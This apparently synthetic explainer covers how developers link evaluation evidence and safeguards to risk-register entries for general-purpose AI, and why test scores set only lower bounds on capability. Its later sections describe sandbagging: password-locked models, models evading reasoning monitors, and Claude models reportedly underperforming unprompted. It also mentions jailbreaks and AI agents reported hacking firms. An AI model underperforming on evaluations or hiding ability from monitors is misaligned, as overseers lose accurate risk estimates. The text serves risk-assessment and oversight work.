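# Linking evaluation evidence and layered safeguards to risk entries for general-purpose AI

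## Risk entries, evidence and safeguards: the background

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of data and can therefore do many kinds of work. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The same model can draft letters, write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate other programs for a user. Because it can do so much, it could also cause harm in many ways, and developers of the most capable models keep track of these.

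A risk register is a maintained record of the risks from a model, with the evidence, safeguards and rating for each. Safety engineers keep a similar record called a hazard log. Each risk entry in the register describes one risk as a scenario that leads to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sketches a scenario that could serve as an entry. A criminal group of moderate means attacks small businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses AI to collect email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. Each step now takes less skill and time, so the attacks happen more often, succeed more often and cost the businesses more.

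A developer with this scenario in its register has to judge how likely it is with this model, how bad it would be, and what could prevent it. Ziosi and colleagues add that the register should also record the scope and assumptions behind each risk, how it was identified, and a history of changes. Otherwise, someone reading the entry a year later cannot tell what its writers assumed.

### Why a fixed use makes things easier

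A hospital infusion pump does one thing, which is deliver a drug into a vein at a set rate. Its engineers can list the ways it might fail (too fast, too slow, air in the line), test each one, and check the results against years of incident reports from similar pumps. Industries with such records can set numerical limits on the risk they will tolerate. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

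Nobody can yet write an entry for a general-purpose model that way. Its uses are open-ended, so the developer has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. What the model can do also depends on how a request is worded and which tools others connect to it. The developer has to assess harm early, but much of it appears only after other companies have built the model into their products. There is also little historical data, and the public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which favour events that drew attention over likely or severe ones.

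Most developers have responded by measuring capability, which is easier to measure than risk, and using it as a proxy. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add protections. The proxy is imperfect. For example, knowing that a model can write ransomware is not enough to estimate how many criminals would use the model, or how many of them could have managed without it. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that evaluation results alone cannot express risk, and they find little guidance on how to feed such results into a wider model of how harm comes about. Links are meant to do this. A link is a recorded statement of which step of a risk entry a piece of evidence or a safeguard bears on, and what it shows.

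### Evidence and safeguards

An evidence item is one result that a developer uses to support or rate an entry. It usually comes from a test, but it can also be a survey or an incident record.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. For the ransomware entry, testers might give the model a hundred deliberately flawed computer networks and count how many it breaks into without help.

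Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. One public competition that Ziosi and colleagues cite collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Those attacks are solid evidence that the models could fail. A red-teaming exercise that finds no failures is much harder to interpret because the result depends on the attackers' skill, and Ziosi and colleagues report that such exercises regularly miss failures before release.

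Elicitation is what testers do to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. For example, they might let the model try each network fifty times instead of once and give it a program for running its own code. Testers often do less elicitation than later users will. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluations may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time and weaker tools than it could have in use.

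A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. An example is a classifier, a separate program that reads each request and blocks those asking for working ransomware. Refusal training, monitoring and limits on who may use the model are safeguards too. (Developers often write "mitigation" and risk-management standards "control"; both words mean much the same thing here.)

Residual risk is what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, calls "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations." If the classifier stops most requests for ransomware, the residual risk is the harm that the criminals can still do with the requests that get through.

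Residual risk is easily confused with marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, such as the developer's previous model or a competitor's. A model can have a tiny marginal risk and a large residual one. If every developer compares its new model with the last one on the market, each increase looks small while the total risk grows, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Anthropic's policy commits the company to acknowledging when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk already posed by other developers' models.

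Refusal training makes it harder to measure a model's capabilities. An ordinary commercial model asked to break into a hundred networks may decline every time, and the resulting score of zero gives almost no information about its ability. Developers therefore prepare a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to refuse less, so that testers can see what it is able to do. If the ordinary version breaks into none of the hundred networks and the helpful-only version breaks into forty, the risk entry should start from forty. The developer can record the refusals as a safeguard, but they may not hold, because an attacker can get around them with a jailbreak (a request worded to trick the model into complying) or steal the model and retrain it.

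Attempts to delete a dangerous ability have a similar problem. Ziosi and colleagues report that "unlearning" methods, which aim to remove knowledge from a trained model, suppress it in most situations, but that determined users can bring it back with prompts or further training.

### Who writes these records

Outsiders mostly see this material in documents that developers write for other readers. The most familiar is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Practice varies considerably between companies, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

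Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model. Each report is close to a risk register written as prose. It covers all of the company's public models, and internal models that the company judges to pose significant extra risk. It sets out the threat models (the specific ways in which a model might cause catastrophe), the evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, and the safeguards and how well they work. It then assesses the remaining risk for each threat and overall, and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify that risk.

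It is also a self-assessment. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate, and the public version may have passages removed. The policy requires outside review only when a report both covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI research, and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions.

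The European Union's Code of Practice adds a further document, the Model Report. Independent experts wrote the Code, which is voluntary, to help developers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the Code to 10 July 2025 and names 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as those that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.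 For such a model, signatories identify and analyse the risks, add safeguards until they judge the risks acceptable, and justify the outcome in the Model Report. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. The Act is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce it. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

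The Model Report may well be the most complete of these records, but the public will seldom see it. Developers send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. According to CSET, they have to publish only a summary, and only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market and publication is necessary to assess or reduce that risk. CSET considers this a serious limit on public scrutiny. It also notes that each developer still chooses its own level of acceptable risk, but has to do so in advance and so cannot quietly relax it as a release date approaches.

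The AI Office is small for the amount of documentation it has to read. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, with 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. It may soon have to read some of these records closely. Days before the new powers began, news broke that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open formal investigations that month over agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Investigators would presumably look at what OpenAI and Anthropic had written down beforehand about cyber risks and loss of control, and on what evidence.

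### Four difficulties

Several things go wrong repeatedly when developers try to put evidence and safeguards behind an entry:

- A test sets only a lower bound, which means it shows that a model can do at least this much without showing that it can do no more.
- One safeguard often serves many entries, so a single failure can weaken all of them at once.
- Some entries have no test behind them.
- Evidence goes out of date as the model, its users and the tools around it change.

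Specialists treat most of this as unsolved. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management and listed 39 open problems for frontier AI, their name for the most advanced general-purpose systems. They classed 19 as conflicts with established risk management, 12 as failures to carry out what people already agree on, and 8 as lacking scientific consensus. They deliberately propose no solutions, and they leave out recording and review to keep the survey manageable. Keeping a register is mostly recording and review, so the survey is better evidence about what goes into an entry than about how to maintain one.

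Ziosi and colleagues come close to describing evaluation results as lower bounds on a system's capabilities. They warn that evaluations may fail to bring out a system's full capabilities, and that small changes in prompting can shift the results. One of the eight questions without consensus is how to design capability evaluations that stay valid as models improve.

They describe a significant shortage of good, widely adopted evaluations. The shortage is probably worse for some risks than for others. Companies' safety frameworks focus on dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or AI research, and cover how people deploy a model less systematically. Discrimination and other harms to people's rights are difficult to estimate at all, and there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. An entry on any of these is more likely to rest on argument than on an evaluation score.

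Discussions of ageing mainly concern safeguards. Users and models change in response to each other, so monitoring becomes harder to keep accurate, and a monitor that has drifted can raise the wrong alarms or none. Ziosi and colleagues raise the same concern about filters between the user and the model, because the ways people use a model change quickly after release.

Shared safeguards are the exception, since the survey does not list them as a separate problem, though two related problems come close. Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence on how well safeguards work "severely limited", because many safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. They also find no settled way to add up risks that depend on one another. Both problems arise when several entries rely on the same classifier. Its developer does not know precisely how often it fails and has no agreed method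 for working out how one failure would affect all those entries.

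## Writing the link between a risk entry and its evidence

Suppose a developer is about to release a general-purpose model and has three risks in its register. The developer, the model and all the numbers here are invented.

| Entry | Scenario | Evidence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A low-skilled attacker uses the model to break into a company's network | The model solved 12 of 40 test tasks; the developer's threshold is 50% | Refusal training, account monitoring, classifier |
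| B | A person with basic science training seeks the model's help with a known biological agent | 0 successes in 60 attempts at a harmless proxy task | Refusal training, account monitoring, classifier |
| C | Someone uses the model to manipulate people on a large scale, with messages tailored to each person | No test | Refusal training, account monitoring |

A proxy task is a safe task that stands in for a dangerous one because it needs similar skills. In account monitoring, the developer watches for suspicious patterns in each customer's use of the model and can close the account.

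Nobody has written the link yet, so a reader can't tell which part of a break-in the 40 tasks resemble or whether the classifier has ever stopped anyone. A developer that starts from a published register still has to add the evidence and explain what it shows. For example, the *Interactive Risk Register* from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, lists 46 risks of AI agents and recommends 88 controls for them. It is a baseline for many different systems, so it can't hold test results for any particular one.

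### From scenario to claims

The developer starts by breaking the scenario into the steps that the harm depends on. For entry A, it might write:

1. The attacker gets the model to help, despite the safeguards.
2. The attacker finds a weakness in the company's network.
3. The attacker uses the weakness to get in.
4. The attacker moves through the network and steals or locks the company's data.

Next, it writes a claim for each step, meaning a sentence that could be true or false, such as "The model cannot reliably find a weakness in a small company's network." No result could confirm or refute a topic such as "cyber capability."

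Then the developer attaches each piece of evidence to the claim it bears on. Suppose each of the 40 tasks gives the model a practice computer with one deliberate flaw, which the model has to find and use to read a hidden file. The result bears on steps 2 and 3. It doesn't bear on step 4, because each task ends once the model is in, or on step 1, because the testers used a helpful-only version of the model.

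Finally, the developer records whether the evidence supports or weakens the claim. The same result can support one claim and weaken another. For example, if a model solves 12 of 40 tasks, that supports the claim that it fails at most tasks of this kind, but weakens the claim that it is no use to a low-skilled attacker. If the developer records the score only as "below threshold", the entry omits the evidence against the second claim.

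An attacker has to complete every step, so a risk entry can rest on one step that the model does badly, but only if the attacker has no other way to get past that step. For example, someone who can't find a weakness may be able to buy a stolen password. If the attacker could do a step without the model, the register should record that next to the model's score, because the model's poor performance there would not stop the attacker.

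Entry B's link works the same way, except that the developer may not be able to publish all of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, suggests sharing fully specified threat models only among trusted networks, in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public version of the link might therefore give the result without naming the exact step that the proxy task stands in for. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest that the developer instead give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

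Entry C needs steps and claims too, even though the developer has no test to attach to them yet.

### The fields of a link

The link between the 40 tasks and entry A might look like this:

| Field | Entry A, steps 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot reliably find and use a weakness in a small company's network |
| Model version | Helpful-only version of the model awaiting release |
| Date | 1 September 2026 |
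| Elicitation | One attempt per task, with a command line and standard security tools; no extra training |
| Result | 12 of 40 tasks solved |
| Threshold | 50% of tasks solved, or 20 of 40 |
| Supports or weakens | Supports the claim, though the model solved some tasks |
| Limits | Nobody defends the practice computers; tasks end at first entry |
| Owner | Head of cyber testing |

The model version matters because a developer usually has several versions of one model, with different tools and safeguards, and will sometimes want to reuse a result from an older model. Under ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, a manufacturer can reuse the analysis of a similar device only after systematically working out what the differences between the two devices could change. A developer could follow the same rule.

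The exact version of the test matters too. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI, in its o3 report, used a modified version of ProtocolQA, a public benchmark about laboratory protocols. OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who didn't know about it would be misled when comparing the score with published ones.

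The elicitation field records how hard the testers tried, and the date shows which tools and methods were available to them. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commit to at least matching the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that scenarios with less sophisticated attackers may need less elicitation. This doesn't justify the single attempt per task in entry A, because even a low-skilled attacker can try more than once and can download an agent that someone more skilled has built.

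A raw count is better than a percentage for reporting the result, because 30% could mean 12 of 40 or 3 of 10, and these deserve different amounts of trust. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

A threshold needs a unit and a reason. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a sample cyber threshold, which METR does not recommend. A model reaches it by solving, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Entry A's 50% is instead a share of the tasks in one particular test. Someone who saw only "50%" in both registers might think the two developers had set the same limit.

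Goemans and colleagues say that a good threshold separates levels of performance that would make a practical difference to real attackers. Ideally, the developer finds it by giving the same tasks to people. If beginners with only a search engine solve 5 of the 40 tasks and junior security staff solve 20, then 20 is a defensible threshold. Without a comparison like that, the developer may have chosen 50% only because it is a round number.

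The limits field covers what the test left out and what could make the conclusion wrong. McCaslin and colleagues call the latter "falsification conditions" and ask whether the developer registered them before seeing the results. Some limits concern the testers. For example, Goemans and colleagues note that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly.

The link's owner must answer questions about the link and correct it. Owning the risk itself is a bigger job. In safety engineering, the risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. The Code describes a way to divide these duties, in which the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run the research or product work that creates the risk.

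### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers write down this kind of reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965, and several other industries have since adopted them.

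Claims Arguments Evidence is a common format in which claims are statements about the system, evidence supports them, and an argument explains why a piece of evidence is a reason to believe a claim. A link in a register does the same job as the argument.

Goemans and colleagues use this format to argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, relying on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a broad claim into smaller ones, such as one for each type of attack. Substitution replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test. For example, "the model cannot help a non-expert find flaws in critical infrastructure" becomes "the model scores below a set level on a suite of practice hacking puzzles". Each argument works only if an extra claim, called a side-claim, is also true.

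Written out in full, the argument from the 40 tasks to entry A goes something like this:

- The model solved 12 of the 40 tasks.
- The tasks are similar enough to the weaknesses in real company networks.
- A model that solves fewer than 20 would not give a low-skilled attacker much help.
- The testers brought out the model's full ability.
- So the model cannot reliably find and use a weakness in a small company's network.

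Only the first line is a test result. The next three are side-claims, and the invented developer has no evidence for any of them yet. The single attempt per task counts against the fourth line. Goemans and colleagues record such objections as "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support the claim.

One claim in the template by Goemans and colleagues is that the system poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of cyberattack. They support it with evidence that the developer monitors for such attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the model offline quickly. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. I think the missing argument matters more than the formatting rule, because monitoring prevents harm only if the developer notices an attack and reacts before the damage is done. Goemans and colleagues list this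 doubt as a defeater, and writing out the argument would have required them to address it.

The other common format is Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s. According to REF's impact case study *The Goal Structuring Notation*, safety cases until then were written almost entirely in prose, which made their arguments unclear and hard to follow. Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 evidence that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

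The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines a type of diagram with six main elements. Rectangles hold claims, called goals, and circles hold references to evidence, called solutions. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how smaller goals together support a larger one. The other three elements record the context, the assumptions and the justification for a choice. Arrows connect the elements, and no goal may support itself, even indirectly.

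A developer could get most of the benefit without a diagram by adding columns for the claim, the argument and the assumptions to its register. But the notation has some features worth copying. A hollow diamond marks a claim that the author has deliberately left undeveloped, and would mark the claims in entry C. One element can also sit under several others, so a diagram would show that all three entries depend on refusal training.

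The standard warns that drawing an argument in its notation does not make the argument true. Feakins and colleagues worry about "paper safety", where people write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made. They see the same worry in Ryan Greenblatt's argument that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. A register is less prone to this problem if its owners add evidence throughout development and record results that weaken a claim as carefully as those that support it.

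### What the Code asks developers to record

Measure 7.3 of the Code covers much of the same ground. Under it, a developer's Model Report to the AI Office has to include:

- the results of its risk modelling, and an estimate of each systemic risk, comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation, and comparisons with human baselines (where applicable), other model versions and other test settings;
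- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any particular run that materially affects the understanding of a risk;
- the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had;
- all the safety mitigations, how they meet the Code's requirement to withstand attack, and their limitations.

The random samples let an outsider check how a test ran. They may reveal problems that the score doesn't show, such as a model that kept refusing or tools that kept crashing. Random selection also stops the developer from picking the most flattering runs. But if crashes had spoiled 4 of the 40 attempts in entry A, five random samples would miss all four about 57% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should when a decision depends on the result.

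Measure 7.3 lists the risk modelling and the evaluation results separately. The developer connects them in the justification that Measure 7.2 requires for why the risks are acceptable. In principle, a developer could fill in every item in Measure 7.3 without stating which step of a scenario each test bears on. The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues helps because it has developers report which threat each test is relevant to and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It covers only the reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks, so a bad test would still pass if it were well reported. A developer would have to adapt it for entry A.

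### Common faults

A test may share an entry's topic without testing any of its steps. Suppose the developer adds to entry A that the model scored 90% on a multiple-choice exam about network security. The exam covers the right subject, but answering multiple-choice questions is not a step in breaking into a network. The score could count as evidence if someone had shown that exam scores predict success at finding real weaknesses, and the link would then have to cite that finding.

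A developer may also cite one score under several entries without justifying each use. The score of 12 out of 40 might appear under entry C as a sign that the model isn't very capable in general. But someone running a manipulation campaign may never need to break into anything. If the developer thinks the campaign depends on stealing personal data, it should add the theft as a step in entry C and attach the score there. Otherwise, the score doesn't belong in C.

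The third fault is to list a safeguard with no evidence that it works, which the invented register does three times. Each safeguard needs a claim for each entry, such as "the classifier blocks requests for help with intrusion, including reworded ones", because the same classifier could do well on entry A and badly on entry B. The more a developer's judgement of the risk depends on its safeguards, the more thoroughly the Code asks it to test how well they work, including under attack. However, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds no agreed way to tell whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. It recommends that developers report performance on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each category of biological risk and for how often the safeguard blocks harmless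 requests.

Developers' published safety frameworks often have a related gap. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk-management standards. The standards expect a risk analysis to produce both a likelihood and a severity. The frameworks mostly compare test results with capability thresholds, and often leave implicit how a result translates into likelihood or severity and how several results combine into one judgement. The equivalent in entry A would be to record only that 30% is below 50%, without saying how many more break-ins to expect or how bad they would be.

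The comparison covers only what these companies had published by 2025, and Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing reasoning may exist internally. They also see limits in the standards, which are abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind. ISO, which publishes many of them, reviews its standards only every five years.

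## Reading test results that set only a lower bound on capability

The link for entry A uses a score of 12 out of 40 to support the claim that the model cannot reliably find and use a weakness in a small company's network. The 12 successes are solid evidence that the model can do those tasks. The 28 failures are much weaker evidence that it cannot do the others, because it had only one attempt at each task and might have succeeded with a second attempt or a better tool.

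The asymmetry fits in one line. Let *s(m)* be the model's success rate on a set of tasks when testers use elicitation method *m*. Let *M* be the set of methods they tried, and let *C* be the best success rate that any method within a user's reach would give. Then

$$C \ge \max_{m \in M} s(m)$$

True capability, *C*, is at least the best score among the methods tried. Trying another method can raise this lower bound or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. If every method scores zero, the bound is *C* ≥ 0, which was already known before the test.

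Anyone who reads a low score as evidence of safety therefore assumes that the testers found a method close to the best one. In the argument for entry A, this assumption was the line "The testers brought out the model's full ability". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, similarly argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration.

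Picking the highest of many estimated success rates also inflates the reported result. If testers try ten equally good methods, each with a 30% chance of success on any task, luck alone will usually push the best score to 16 or 17 out of 40 tasks, above the expected 12. The testers can correct for this by running the winning method again and reporting the second result.

Success on a test also shows only that the model can do the tested task. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and EU rules, says that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level of capability, but that passing them does not show the model has reached that level. This makes sense if the tested task is easier than causing the harm. A model that can troubleshoot a harmless laboratory procedure might still be unable to help with a dangerous one.

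OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model as a lower bound", because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. OpenAI still tries to get close to what a capable attacker could extract, so it tests a helpful-only version of the model at the most capable settings, with the best available scaffolds (the programs and tools around a model that let it work on a task). If it plans to release the model's weights (the numbers set by training), it also tests how much capability further training would add.

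AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the point of these evaluations is to put an upper bound on capability. The objection is fair, because a developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs to know what the model can't do. A lower bound doesn't show this, so the developer also has to estimate how far the true capability might lie above the score.

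### How far a score can move

A model's test score can be far below what the model is capable of. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites a 2024 experiment by Glazunov and Brand on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark of security tasks. Glazunov and Brand improved a model's performance by up to 20 times by giving it tools and having it reason step by step, among other changes.

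A score can't exceed 100%, so a twentyfold gain is possible only from a starting score of 5% or less. The largest gains therefore come from the near-zero scores that a developer is most likely to treat as harmless. "Up to 20 times" is also the best case, so it is weak evidence of the typical gain. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning into most leading models, so today's starting scores probably already include part of that gain.

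In some experiments, researchers train a capable model to hide an ability, so they know what it can really do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes several. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the user typed a password. Further training on a few good examples often brought the hidden ability back. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared elicitation techniques on models of this kind and on models whose internal workings had been altered to block an ability. Better prompts recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task, only further training recovered it from the altered model. A tester who used only prompts on that task would have recorded a low score even though the model had the ability.

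These models are artificial, and their capabilities may be hidden less deeply than any that become hidden in ordinary training. But the models still show that whether a test finds a capability can depend on the method used.

Refusals also make test results understate a model's capability, so testers prefer a helpful-only version. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared open models with and without their safeguards. It multiplied each model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions that need similar knowledge. The difference between the versions with and without safeguards grew with model size in the two families tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Two families are too few to show that this holds in general, and both had fairly light safeguards.

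### How much elicitation is enough

Shah and colleagues aim for the score that the model would reach with about as much extra work as "a motivated bad actor" would put in, such as further training, better prompts or more computing time. They admit that this gives no clear stopping point, since the score can always be improved. A developer could put in more effort than any attacker would, but they think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They leave open how much effort is right.

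Appendix 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during the test. Their elicitation has to match what people who might misuse the model could do, as well as the model's expected use. If a developer plans to sell the model inside a coding tool, for example, it should test the model with that tool or an equivalent one. If the developer knows that similar models already run inside another product, and can't rule out the same use of its own model, it should test for that use too.

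Good elicitation takes time and staff. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests of systemic risk. It also calls for enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that would artificially lower a score.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation with Appendix 3.2. The practices it records include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests, and "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents careful elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating models.

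### When a model underperforms on purpose

A test can miss an ability because testers fail to bring it out. A model might also perform worse than it could because of how its developer trained it, an instruction it received, or a goal it acquired in training. Researchers call this sandbagging. OpenAI lists it as a research category and defines it as the ability and tendency to respond to evaluations in a way that differs significantly from performance in real conditions.

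Mahran describes a way to expose some underperformance. Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights. A model that is doing its best gets steadily worse as the noise grows. Models instructed to underperform got better, significantly so in all 17 pairings of model and benchmark, probably because noise disrupts the underperformance before it disrupts the underlying ability. In a smaller test, Mistral Large was instructed to do its best but came across a reason to underperform in a developer's note. In two runs on 30 school maths problems, noise raised its accuracy from 66.6% to 100%.

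Reading a model's written reasoning also helps. In a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, a monitor checked the reasoning and answers of models instructed to underperform. Of the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor missed 2–6% when the models didn't know about it and 16–36% when they did. A developer therefore couldn't treat a clean result from the monitor as proof that a model had done its best.

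In most of this work, researchers told or trained the models to underperform, so it shows that models can underperform but gives little idea of how often they do so unprompted. In a 2024 experiment that Mahran cites, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus appear to have underperformed without anyone giving them a goal.

If sandbagging becomes a real problem, OpenAI plans either to find elicitation methods that overcome it or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model would score without it. The second option is difficult because OpenAI would no longer trust the model's test results, so it would presumably have to estimate the bound from other information, such as the performance of similar models.

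### Why behaviour alone gives no ceiling

Mahran proves a version of this problem mathematically. The paper starts from the idea that a judge can only use differences it notices.

A judge that marks worked solutions to sums might read only the final answer. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. The judge treats two solutions with the same answer as identical, even if the reasoning in one is flawed, so it effectively sorts the 20 solutions into ten groups of two. Mahran calls such a sorting a partition.

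The judge now runs an "echo test". It sends a solution and accepts any reply that it can't tell apart from what it sent. Suppose it tests three models:

- Ada's model reads both the reasoning and the answer. It always replies with the right answer and valid reasoning.
- Ben's model reads only the answer, and replies in the same way.
- Cal's model also reads only the answer, and misreads every 8 as a 3.

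Cal's model gives the same reply to a 3 and an 8, so it must fail on one of them. The other two models pass every time with identical replies, so the judge can't tell which of them detects flawed reasoning. A pass shows that a model detects at least as much as the judge does, but not how much more.

Adding a second judge that reads the reasoning helps only if the model cooperates. With that judge, Ada's model can show its skill by sending flawed solutions back as flawed. But if it keeps replying with valid reasoning, it fails on every flawed solution, just as Ben's model does, and the judges can't tell whether it lacks the skill or is hiding it.

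By the same reasoning, any model that notices every difference a weaker model notices can ignore the extra differences and copy the weaker model exactly. No evaluator that sees only behaviour can then tell the two apart. Mahran concludes that a safety case must assume the model cooperated if it argues from behaviour alone that the model lacks an ability. In the formula, continuing to prompt a model that conceals its ability perfectly increases *M* but never raises the maximum.

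The theorem concerns only the ability to tell things apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for a task. It shows that a model could perfectly imitate a weaker one, but not whether any real model would want to or could work out how. The model would also need to know how the weaker model behaves. The mathematics assumes exact distinctions, whereas real models notice some differences only some of the time.

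In a register, the claim that the model cooperated with testing needs its own evidence, which has to come from outside ordinary testing. The developer can change the model, as Tice and colleagues did by adding noise, and see whether new ability appears. It can also use records that the model can't write to, such as a system log. It should not treat a suspiciously poor score by itself as a sign of concealment, because under Mahran's assumptions a detector that did so would flag every model that is really weaker and miss any model that conceals its ability perfectly.

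### Working through entries B and A

Entry B records 0 successes in 60 attempts. If the model's true chance of success per attempt is *p*, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)^60, assuming the attempts are independent. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the 95% upper limit is about 5% per attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts quickly gives about the same limit.

Because users can try again, a 5% chance of success per attempt gives about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10). To bring the ten-attempt figure below 5%, the developer would need roughly 585 attempts without a success. The 40% may be too high for this entry, since a person with basic science training might not recognise which of ten answers was right. In entry A, the attacker can tell at once when an attempt succeeds, because the break-in works.

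More importantly, the 5% limit applies only to the elicitation method that the testers used. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 60 attempts more than half the time. If a better method then raised that rate 20-fold, as in the best case on CyberSecEval 2, the model would succeed on 20% of attempts and have an almost 90% chance of at least one success in ten. Nobody has shown that such a gain is likely in biology, but 0 out of 60 wouldn't have ruled it out.

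For entry A, the question is how much later methods would add to 12 out of 40:

| Gain from later methods | Tasks solved | Score | Against the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 30% | Below |
| Half as much again | 18 | 45% | Below, by two tasks |
| Two-thirds as much again | 20 | 50% | Reached |
| Double | 24 | 60% | Over |

Retrying alone could double the score. Suppose the model solves 7 of the tasks every time, 25 of them one time in five, and 8 never. With one attempt per task, it solves 12 on average, which is the score in the register. With five attempts, it has about a 67% chance of solving each of the 25, and the average rises to about 24. The developer can't tell from one attempt per task whether its model is like this, but it could find out with little extra testing.

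### Setting a safety margin

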